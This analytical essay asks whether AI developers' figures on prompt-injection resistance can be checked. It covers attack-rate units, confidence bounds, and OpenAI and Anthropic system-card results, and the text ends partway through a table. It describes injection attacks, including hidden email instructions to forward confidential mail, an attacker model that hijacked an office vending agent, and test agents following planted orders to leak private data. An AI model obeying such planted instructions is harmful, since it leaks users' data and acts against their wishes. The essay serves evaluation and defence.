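# Can AI developers' claims about prompt-injection resistance be checked?

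## What a claim of injection resistance says, and what an outsider can check

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction, so the model does what the attacker wants instead of what the developer or user asked for. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the rules set by the developer or operator. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file for an AI agent to read. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, a code shell or an email account, so a successful injection can make it forward a message or delete a file.

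Companies that sell agents make claims about how well their products resist prompt injection. These claims appear mostly in system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its safety tests of a model at release, and sometimes in marketing. In its November 2025 launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic called the model harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model. A firm deciding whether to give an agent access to its email would want to know whether that is true. Usually it cannot rerun the test because the attacks are secret, so it has to work out from the published figures what the test could have shown.

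### An email with a hidden instruction

Suppose that a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. One message, apparently from a supplier, ends in a few lines of white text on a white background, which the user sees as blank space. The agent receives the full text, including the hidden lines, which tell it to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before doing anything else. If the attack works, the agent forwards those emails and still gives the user a good summary. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes nearly the same case, with an agent that drafts replies to meeting requests. An instruction in black type, deep in a long thread, would reach the model in the same way; the white text only helps hide it from the user.

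A human assistant would see that a supplier has no authority to give such orders. This is harder for a language model because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the body of the email as one sequence of text, and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's data to the database engine separately, so the engine never executes the data. A language model has no such separation inside it. Developers can put tags around outside text, or train the model to rank its instructions above anything it finds in a document,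 but David C thinks these methods impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't inherently make it, and that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) identifies the same cause in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, where it says that current agents generally combine trusted instructions and untrusted data into a single input.

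A model's own resistance can be measured only as a frequency, in a particular test against particular attacks, so claims about it take the form of rates. David C puts more trust in limits outside the model, such as withholding privileged tools from an agent while it reads mail from strangers. An engineer can verify such a limit by inspecting the design.

### Surfaces, safeguards and false alarms

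How often attacks succeed depends first on the surface, meaning the setting in which an agent meets untrusted content. A browser agent meets it in web pages, a coding agent in repositories and documentation, and a computer-use agent, which operates the mouse and keyboard, anywhere on the screen. Untrusted text can also arrive in the output of programs the agent runs, or through connectors, which link the agent to services such as a cloud drive or a mail account. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. Without added protections or extended thinking (a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts), Shade achieved 17.5% of its attack goals in coding and 28.6% in computer use within 200 attempts.

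Added protections of this sort, such as classifiers, filters and prompts that ask the user to confirm an action, are called safeguards. They can matter more than the model. For the browser extension that runs Opus 4.5, Anthropic published three attack success rates for the same attacker: 8.0% with the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. A developer that quoted only the last figure would be describing the extension, and a customer who used the same model directly through an API would not get that protection.

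Most safeguards discussed here are injection classifiers, which label content as containing an injection or not. A classifier's recall is the share of real injections it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless content it wrongly flags. Neither figure means much alone, since a classifier that flagged every message would have a recall of 100%. Users notice a third measure, precision, which is the share of alarms that are real injections and also depends on how rare injections are.

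If a mail service handles a million messages a day and 100 of them carry an injection, a classifier with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 99 of the injections and also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms would be real, a precision of about 1%. On a test set split evenly between injections and harmless text, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%. A developer can therefore report excellent results from a balanced test even though the product, in ordinary traffic, blocks about a hundred legitimate messages for each attack it stops.

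Relative figures also leave the actual rate unknown. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic reported that its new browser safeguards had a false-positive rate 15 times lower in production traffic. That could mean a fall from 15% to 1%, or from 0.15% to 0.01%. Someone with a thousand harmless items a week would end up with ten false alarms a week in the first case and about one every ten weeks in the second.

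### What the successes are divided by

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, which is how often attacks achieve the attacker's goal. Testers report it in three ways. The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The per-scenario rate is the share of test situations in which at least one attack succeeded. Success within k attempts is the probability that at least one of k attacks on a scenario succeeds. A per-scenario rate is complete only if the tester also states how many attempts each scenario received, and it then estimates success within that many attempts.

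The same data can give very different attack success rates depending on the unit counted. Anthropic's browser test in the Opus 4.6 card used 389 scenarios with ten attack strings each. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking and no safeguards, attacks succeeded in 6.40% of attempts and 18.77% of scenarios (73 of 389). Either figure could be reported as the headline result. The gap was wider in a public competition that Gray Swan ran in 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, but participants broke every model on every target behaviour.

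Some published attack success rates are easy to misread because they measure success per attempt. Anthropic reported a 1% attack success rate for its improved browser extension against an attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. The company calculated this rate as a share of the attacks that the model encountered. The chance that at least one of the 100 attempts succeeds is a different figure, and it is higher.

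OpenAI reports a robustness score, the share of attacks resisted, which is one minus the attack success rate measured in the same unit. VentureBeat quoted a score of 0.963 for the company's GPT-5.5, equivalent to an attack success rate of 3.7%. Near the top of this scale, a small drop in the score means a large increase in risk, since going from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the share of attacks that work.

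Someone also has to decide what counts as a successful attack, and that decision can change the measured result considerably. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested a coding agent's resistance to indirect injection and applied two judging procedures to the same 14,560 runs. The procedures nearly agreed on complete successes, at 5.6% and 5.3%. When partial compliance was included, the share of influenced runs was 7.6% under one procedure and 12.6% under the other.

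### From one attempt to a hundred

A real attacker can often try again, so it is tempting to convert a one-attempt rate into a rate for many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer a current model, can still be used to test this. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed them from Anthropic's launch chart: 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. With p = 0.047, the formula gives 38% at ten attempts, which is not far off, and 99% at a hundred, which is far too high.

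The formula also overestimates attack success in other tests. CAISI tried five malicious tasks on an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found an average success rate of 57%. After 25 attempts at each task, the average was 80%, while the formula gives practically 100%. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes newer Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, both for one attempt and for up to 15 attempts.

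| Test | One attempt | Attempts (k) | Formula gives | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gray Swan | 12.5% | 10 | 74% | 60.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5, Anthropic's browser test | 6.40% | 10 | 48% | 18.77% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
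| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula fails because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that in one test of 100 scenarios, every attempt has a 5% chance of success, while in another, attacks always succeed in five scenarios and never in the other 95. Both tests have a one-attempt success rate of 5%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will have succeeded in about 99% of scenarios in the first test but only 5% in the second. The correct calculation applies the formula to each scenario with its own p and then averages the results. For repeated attempts, this average is lower than what the formula gives for the average p, unless every scenario has the same p.

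A simple mixture of scenarios reproduces the whole series for Opus 4.5. If attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios and succeed on about 7.5% of attempts in the other 63%, the expected rates are 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%. Other mixtures would fit about as well, so this is not evidence that a third of the scenarios were immune to attack. But it does show that an ordinary spread in success rates across scenarios is enough to produce the measured curve. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark with 21 scenarios and 50 trials on each, found a spread of this size, with success rates above 70% in seven scenarios and below 20% in nine, including three without a single success.

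So converting one unit into another requires results for each scenario, not just the headline figure. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce content that its developer forbids. The mathematics is the same. They assume that the success probabilities of individual requests follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that have never succeeded after k attempts then shrinks in proportion to k^(−α) for large k, so a small α means that some requests keep failing for a long time. From 100 trials per request, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a baseline method. The method needs a count of successes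 for every request, which developers seldom publish, and the fitted values apply only to the set of requests, attacker and judge used in the test.

Rankings can also change with k, the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods on the same model, and the one that was weaker on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. A table of one-attempt rates may therefore rank two defences in the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying.

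The formula also assumes that the tenth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. An attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the attack improves along the way, so the success rate can rise faster than the formula predicts, and the formula is not an upper limit for such an attacker.

### What zero successes can support

Developers sometimes report that no attack worked. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. The true rate could still be somewhat above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound, which is the largest p that would still produce no successes one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and because ln(1 − p) is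 close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. For 129 scenarios, that is about 2.3%.

That is a respectable result, but the bound holds only if the trials are independent. If the 129 scenarios were variations on 20 templates, the effective sample size could be closer to 20 and the bound closer to 14%. Making ten attempts at each scenario would not give 1,290 independent trials either, because attempts at the same scenario share whatever makes it hard.

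The other condition is that the bound covers only attacks like those in the sample. For example, Anthropic reported in its November 2025 card for Opus 4.5 that, with extended thinking, the attack success rate in the computer-use test was 0.0% even within 200 attempts. All the 200-attempt rates in that table are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests 14 attack goals, and no successes on 14 goals supports an upper bound of about 19%. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. In its February 2026 card, it reported that attacks on the same model, with the same setting and again without safeguards, succeeded on 78.6% of goals within 200 attempts. The earlier 0.0% was still a valid measurement for the old attacker. Anthropic also cautioned that the new test was deliberately harsh, with simplified scenarios and injections that the agent could always find, and that rates in real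 use would probably be lower.

### Six questions for any claim

Six questions determine how much an outsider can take from a developer's figure. They apply in the same form to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

1. Which attacks did the tester use, and can anyone outside see them? There are decent reasons for secrecy. Gray Swan planned to keep the leaderboard built from its competition private so that developers would not fit their models to known attacks and criminals would not reuse them. Secrecy towards the developer can even make a result more credible. It has a price, all the same: when Opus 4.6 did worse on this benchmark with extended thinking than without it, Anthropic could not find out why, since it had no access to the scenarios or to the model's outputs.

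2. Did the attacker adapt? A fixed attack set is a list of attacks written in advance, which stays the same whatever the system does. An adaptive attacker, human or program, revises its attacks after seeing the response. Anthropic itself warns in both cards that fixed sets can give a false sense of security, and CAISI found much higher success rates once its testers wrote attacks for the particular model in front of them.

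3. What is the unit? The answer should include the number of attempts, the number of scenarios and the rule for counting a success.

4. Which product configuration did the tester run? Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that any result belongs to a configured system: the model, the software around it, the environment it acts in and the person or institution that delegates the task. The settings for reasoning and safeguards are part of that configuration, and so is the list of tools. A rate for "the model" without them does not describe anything a customer can buy.

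5. What did the defence cost in blocked legitimate work? An agent that refuses to open any email is immune to injection by email. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, reports for each task how often attacks succeeded and also how much useful work the agents completed with and without an attack present. Few product claims come with both halves.

6. Who ran the test? An outside tester removes one obvious temptation but does not guarantee a fair comparison. Gray Swan ran the injection test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) on 85 recorded agent sessions, using an attacker trained against Claude models. The report itself advises caution in comparing models on that basis, and one can see why: attacks tuned to one company's models may be a milder test for everybody else's. Money is part of this question too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors of the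 2025 competition, alongside the UK AI Security Institute, and their own models were among the targets.

### Claims that are false and claims that nobody can check

Poor answers to these questions do not make a claim false. If a developer asserted that no injection can succeed, a single reproducible success would disprove it. But if a developer states that a model resisted 99.8% of attacks in an internal set, an outsider who cannot see the attacks can neither confirm nor refute it. The statement may well be true, and the developer may have done careful work, so calling it misleading on that ground alone would be as hasty as relying on it. Zhu and Cai similarly consider a system card good evidence that a developer ran certain tests and disclosed certain failures, but weak evidence on replication, complete denominators and the fairness of comparisons.

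Even when the test data are secret, an outsider can check whether the published rates are consistent with each other. The success rate within k attempts cannot be lower than the one-attempt rate and, unless the attacker learns from earlier attempts, cannot be more than k times as high. Percentages also have to correspond to whole numbers of cases, as Anthropic's per-scenario browser rates do for 389 scenarios. Converting percentages to counts also shows when a difference is too small to be meaningful. In the Opus 4.5 card, computer-use attacks on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded within 200 attempts for 92.9% of goals with safeguards and 85.7% without them. The apparently worse result with safeguards is a difference of one goal out of 14.

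Comparing successive cards can also correct a misreading of the earlier one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* presented the 63% figure as a rate for hidden instructions, or indirect injection. The November card contains two charts from Gray Swan's benchmark, one for indirect injection alone and one that adds direct attacks and jailbreaks. In the February 2026 card, after correcting grading errors with Gray Swan, Anthropic put Opus 4.5 at 16.5% within 100 attempts for indirect injection alone. The corrections may explain part of the difference, but the 63% almost certainly comes from the combined chart. Someone worried about hidden instructions in emails would have been looking at the wrong number. An outsider could discover this only because Anthropic published results for Opus 4.5 twice and mentioned the regrading.

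Tests of the released product need no cooperation from the developer. Anyone with an account can plant instructions in their own mailbox or web page and watch what the agent does. One successful attack refutes a claim of immunity, but not a claim that 0.2% of attempts succeed. Even 20 successes in 100 attempts might only mean that the outsider's attacks were stronger than the developer's. That result is still useful to the firm with the mailboxes, because criminals do not limit themselves to the developer's set of attacks either. Testers should record the model version, the settings and the date, because a developer can change a classifier on its own servers overnight, and the same attack may then have a different result.

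## OpenAI: high scores on internal attack sets

OpenAI reported on prompt injection in four system cards between April and September 2026. The fourth no longer included the only test from the first. To estimate how much OpenAI's models improved over those five months, readers must compare tests that use different attacks and different units, and most of those attacks are private to OpenAI.

### The connector test

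The score of 0.963 that VentureBeat quoted for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April. It is the share of known attacks arriving through connectors that the model resisted. GPT-5.4-thinking had scored 0.998 on the same test, so the attack success rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI did not comment on the increase, although it added a note in the same card explaining a lower score for hateful content.

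The difference between the two scores is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI does not give the number of attacks, but a share can only round to 0.998 if there were about 400 trials or more. With 400 trials, the scores would mean one successful attack against GPT-5.4-thinking and about fifteen against GPT-5.5. This assumes the trials were independent, which they would not be if OpenAI ran a few scenarios repeatedly.

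OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* on 9 July 2026. GPT-5.6 comes in three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI repeated the connector test for this card and added a second test, with stronger attacks aimed at web search and function calls.

| Model | Connectors, April card | Connectors, July card | Search and function calls, July card |
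|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-thinking | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4-thinking | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.963 | 1.000 | no score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.999 | 0.897 |

By July GPT-5.5 had a perfect score, while the scores of the three older models were unchanged to three decimal places. OpenAI gives a general warning that comparison values come from recent snapshots of a model and may vary slightly. So it may have improved GPT-5.5 after April, or the April run may have contained an error. The difference matters to a customer who deployed the model in April, because if OpenAI improved it later, the version they deployed really did fail against one attack in 27.

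The last column is more informative than the other two because it shows that a model with a near-perfect score on known attacks can do much worse on somewhat stronger ones. GPT-5.4-thinking resisted 99.8% of the connector attacks but only 69.7% of the stronger ones, which OpenAI describes as having largely the same format.

On 6 August OpenAI published another card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), for updated versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT. It reports a score of 1.000 for Sol on connectors and no score for the stronger attacks. Three days earlier, OpenAI had added results from a much harder test to the July card, but those results were for the July versions, which remained in use in ChatGPT Work and in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

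In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), OpenAI retired both older tests on the ground that recent models had saturated them, meaning that scores were so near the maximum that the tests no longer separated one model from another. That is plainly true of the connector test, but harder to accept for the search and function-call test, where more than one attack in twelve still worked against Sol and Luna in July. Astra may well have closed that gap, but the card has no final score to show it. Saturating a benchmark also doesn't establish that a model is safe. OpenAI elsewhere applies the word "saturated" to injection benchmarks on which its latest model scores above 97%, and at 97%, three attacks in a hundred still succeed.

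### How GPT-Red learns to attack

The harder test uses GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post of 15 July, explains the method behind it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in its Atlas browser, describes an earlier attacker of this kind.

GPT-Red is trained through self-play, which means it trains against a varied group of defending models that are learning at the same time. They train on simulated scenarios, each with a threat model that specifies what the attacker controls (such as the body of an email or part of a file) and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red writes an injection, observes how the defending model responds, and revises. It is rewarded whenever it causes a valid failure. The defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and for completing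 their assigned task. If they were rewarded only for resisting, they could succeed by ignoring every email. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI had used weaker precursors in the same way for each production model since GPT-5.3. It keeps GPT-Red in-house because a model trained to hijack agents would be useful to criminals.

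There is good evidence that GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI compared it with human testers by rebuilding the indirect-injection competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who came from Gray Swan, several AI developers including OpenAI, and the American and British government institutes. GPT-Red and the humans each attacked GPT-5.1 in a fixed set of scenarios not used to train GPT-Red. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

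Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the comparison, because it ran on the company's internal copy of the public competition. The post's text also doesn't include how many attempts each side had, and a program that makes a thousand attempts where a person makes ten would win on volume alone. GPT-5.1 was by then an old and weak target, with the lowest scores in the table above. The comparison supports the claim that, in unfamiliar scenarios, GPT-Red finds many weaknesses that the human testers missed.

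OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack a working product, an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red developed its attacks in a simulation, then achieved all three of its goals against the live agent, including cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. The test covered only one machine, but it shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a deployed agent.

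### New scenarios, same attacker

OpenAI measures how well its models resist GPT-Red in held-out environments, which are scenarios kept out of training. This rules out one misleading reason for a high score, that the model learned only to recognise a particular inbox and planted instruction from its training. A high score therefore means that the model learned something that carries over to new scenarios.

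After training on many thousands of GPT-Red's injections, the model could still have learned to recognise GPT-Red's style, such as its usual pretexts, typical length or way of phrasing demands. It would then do well in held-out environments as long as GPT-Red wrote the attacks, but a criminal with a different style might succeed much more often. Testing in held-out environments can't reveal this weakness unless the attacks also come from an attacker that wasn't used in training.

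In the fixed jailbreak test for Astra, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and printed 95% confidence intervals beside the results. Astra's card describes no such split for the internal prompt-injection test. Gray Swan's test, reported in the same card, is the closest thing to an injection test with a held-out attacker.

### Astra measured twice

In OpenAI's internal test, robustness against indirect injections by GPT-Red rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. Attack success therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, by a factor of 18. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the same 3.77% for Sol, taken from the August addition to the GPT-5.6 card.

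For the outside test, Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, computer use and tool calls. Averaged over the target behaviours, the estimated rate of success within 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and about a third of that, 8.5%, for Astra. OpenAI published both results a few paragraphs apart.

These results do not contradict each other, and part of the gap between them comes from the unit of measurement. OpenAI divides the number of successes by all queries to the defending model. GPT-Red works by trial and error, so that total includes its early, failed probes. A rate of 0.21% is one success in about 480 queries. If GPT-Red made 10 queries in each scenario, it succeeded in at most 2.1% of scenarios, but if it made 480, it could have succeeded in all of them. OpenAI does not publish the number of queries per scenario, and it reported GPT-Red's own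 strength as a share of scenarios instead.

To compare the two tests roughly, one can apply the formula for repeated attempts from the first section to the internal rates.

| Model | Internal, per query | Formula for 15 attempts | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 44% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 3.1% | 8.5% |

The formula usually overestimates, so the change of unit could explain the whole difference for Sol, but not for Astra. With attacks fixed in advance, a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts requires a one-attempt rate of at least 0.57% (8.5% divided by 15) on Gray Swan's set, which is 2.7 times OpenAI's internal rate. Gray Swan's attacks or scenarios must therefore have been harder for Astra than GPT-Red's. This could be because some of Astra's resistance is specific to the attacker it trained against, or because Gray Swan's scenarios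 were tougher in general.

The outside figure also comes from what OpenAI calls a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", a saved version of the model running with safeguards. OpenAI does not list the safeguards in the card or say whether Sol had them too. If Sol did not, some of the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% is due to the safeguards rather than the model. For another test in the card, of unintended actions in workplace software, OpenAI gives rates with and without the policy that tells an agent when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy cut Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0% but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Rates with and without safeguards on the Gray Swan test would have shown how much of the fall was due to the model.

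The internal figures give a firm choosing between the two models a decent reason to prefer Astra, because the same kind of attacker had far less success against it in the same kind of test. They are a poor guide to how much freedom to give it. The outside figure is better for that, because an attacker who can send one email can as easily send 15. An attacker who made 15 attempts at each of 12 harmful goals, chosen the way Gray Swan chose its goals, would achieve about one of the goals on average. If one of the 12 is a fraudulent payment, the firm will want a person to approve payments whichever model it buys. Neither figure is the probability of a breach in ordinary use, where most messages contain no attack.

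Another result, which OpenAI classes under alignment rather than injection, shows how much scores depend on the test. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task and a simulated message board where it had planted instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. This is very close to an indirect injection as defined here. OpenAI reports that Sol, which had resisted 96.23% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, followed the planted instructions in 52% of samples, while Astra followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure does not measure how often it would occur in ordinary use. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra released later in September, took the forbidden action in 11% of the samples where it found the board.

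### Did GPT-5.6 improve on GPT-5.5?

OpenAI presented GPT-5.6 as a large step forward. In the July post, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to and including GPT-5.5, and that Sol had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best production model of four months earlier. Outside evidence shows a much smaller improvement. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes Gray Swan results for competitors, and there the two models are practically level, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases for Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own card gives 27.0% for Sol, but Gray Swan's results differ between cards, so only comparisons within one card are safe.

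The simplest explanation is that the two companies were reporting on different things. The sixfold improvement and the lowest failure rate in the post are both for direct injection, where the user is the attacker. Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but its failure rate for indirect attacks was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. A business worried about hostile emails needs the indirect figure, which was not in the July post or the original July card. OpenAI added it on 3 August. Sol, the flagship, did worst of the three GPT-5.6 models on that test, with TechRepublic reporting rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

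The unnamed comparison model is probably older than GPT-5.5, since four months before the post was mid-March and GPT-5.5 came out in late April. GPT-5.5 was trained against a precursor of GPT-Red, so some of the improvement could have come with that model. In that case, Sol would look much better than the older model but little better than GPT-5.5.

Alternatively, the training may have carried over poorly to attacks developed outside OpenAI. Astra's later result is evidence against a strong version of this explanation, because Astra was trained with the same approach at a larger scale and did much better on Gray Swan's set. That evidence is weakened because it is unknown how much the safeguards contributed to the result.

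Finally, measuring success within 15 attempts can hide progress. If each attempt in a scenario succeeds half the time, the attacker is almost certain to succeed within 15, and if that rate falls to a quarter, the attacker still succeeds 98.7% of the time. Sol could therefore have become noticeably harder to hijack on a single attempt in such scenarios with hardly any effect on the published figure.

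These explanations can all be partly true, and the published figures do not show how much each contributes. I would put most weight on the first because it needs no assumption about unpublished data. OpenAI's most impressive numbers for GPT-5.6 did not measure resistance to hidden instructions in third-party content.

### Zero successes, and what human testers found

On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix about a new product, dots, to the Astra card. A dot is an Astra-powered agent that runs continuously and has its own browser and access to the user's email and other services. It reads a lot of unsolicited text, so OpenAI tested it with an internal version of GPT-Red, which received the agent's confirmation policy and tool descriptions.

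In the first test, each run delivered 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks. OpenAI completed 100 runs, for a total of 16,600 attack emails, and recorded no successful attacks. In the second test, GPT-Red repeatedly refined one email using the agent's responses, and 100 such chains produced no successes in 2,638 valid attempts. This is a better test than the connector scores because an adaptive attacker with inside knowledge faced something close to the real product.

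Emails in the same run share an inbox, and attempts in the same chain build on each other, so they are not independent. It is therefore safer to use the 100 runs and the 100 chains as the sample sizes. The 95% upper bound on GPT-Red's attack success rate is then about 3% per run or per chain.

OpenAI's internal and external human testers could not get the agent to act on hidden instructions or attachments, and their attempts to send data to outside addresses generally failed. Their early work did expose problems in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation, and OpenAI changed the confirmation policy in response. OpenAI acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain. It judged the release appropriate because attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, together with either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce.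 The attacker that beat human testers by 84% to 13% on GPT-5.1 scored zero here, while human testers found weaknesses. The two groups did not face identical conditions, but the result is a reason not to rely on one attacker, however strong, to represent all of them.

### The case for OpenAI's approach

OpenAI could have kept reporting scores of 1.000 on an easy test, but it switched to one on which its flagship scored 96.23%. Two months after the GPT-5.6 launch, it also published an outside result that makes its newest model look worse than its internal result does. Both decisions suggest that OpenAI was not interested only in flattering numbers.

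OpenAI reports in the GPT-Red post that it also checked whether the resistance reduced usefulness, using general capability tests and special tests for refusing legitimate work. It found normal capabilities unaffected. This is plausible, given the reward for completing the original task. But the text of the post gives no rates, and OpenAI designed the refusal tests itself.

The cards have public change logs with dated entries. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration, and named the cause. The change in GPT-5.5's connector score deserved a similar entry.

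### OpenAI's answers to the six questions

1. **Which attacks, and can anyone see them?** The connector attacks and GPT-Red's injections are private, as is GPT-Red. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks come from a third party, which at least means that OpenAI did not write its own examination.

2. **Did the attacker adapt?** In the connector test, no: OpenAI describes those attacks as known ones. GPT-Red does adapt, most clearly in the second test of dots. Gray Swan's attacks came out of live competitions, but for Astra they were a fixed set.

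3. **What is the unit?** For GPT-Red it is successes per query, without the number of queries per scenario. For Gray Swan it is success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts, averaged over behaviours. The connector scores have neither a stated number of attacks nor a rule for repeated attempts.

4. **Which configuration?** The Gray Swan figure for Astra is for a version with unspecified safeguards, and the card leaves open whether Sol had the same ones. The internal injection results do not come with a list of safeguards either. The tests of dots are the clearest, since they name the product and its confirmation policy.

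5. **What did the defence cost?** OpenAI offers assurances for GPT-5.6 but no false-positive rate for injection. For dots it does not report what happened to the 334 harmless emails in each run. For biological misuse the Astra card does have both halves: the outside tester SecureBio found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, against 66.2% and 99% for Sol. A buyer can see there that some extra protection cost some legitimate work.

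6. **Who ran the test?** OpenAI ran all the internal ones, using an attacker that had also supplied training material. The Gray Swan evaluation was a collaboration, and OpenAI chose to publish it. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, added to the card on 22 September, the injection section covers only OpenAI's internal tests.

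## Anthropic: detailed rates on test environments nobody else can run

Anthropic publishes far more detail about prompt injection than OpenAI does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, reports attack success rates for coding, computer use and browsing. It gives each rate with and without safeguards, with and without extended thinking, and both per attempt and per scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, has much the same breakdown. Outsiders can learn a lot by comparing these rates but cannot rerun the tests, because Anthropic keeps the environments and attacks private.

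Both models have successors. In a model report dated 2 October, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a faster and cheaper complement to Claude Opus 5.5. The rates below describe Anthropic's products as they stood in May and July. They cannot be applied to a newer model, because Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor on two of the three surfaces.

### How the tests worked

For coding, Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. The standard version found no successful attacks against Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan used 40 scenarios to train a stronger version against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. The stronger version then made 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against the newer models. The computer-use test had 14 scenarios, also with 200 attempts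 at each.

For browsing, Anthropic worked with professional red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. In its earlier post on browser use, Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI's later results with GPT-Red suggest otherwise.

The red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7 in complex web environments, and Anthropic selected 129 environments that it had kept out of training. Each model faced ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the harmful action had taken place. In the May test, Anthropic counted only the injections that a model had seen, so a model could not score well by failing to reach the page.

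These are the results for the Opus models with extended thinking. The scenario columns give the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Surface and model | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, safeguards | Scenarios, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
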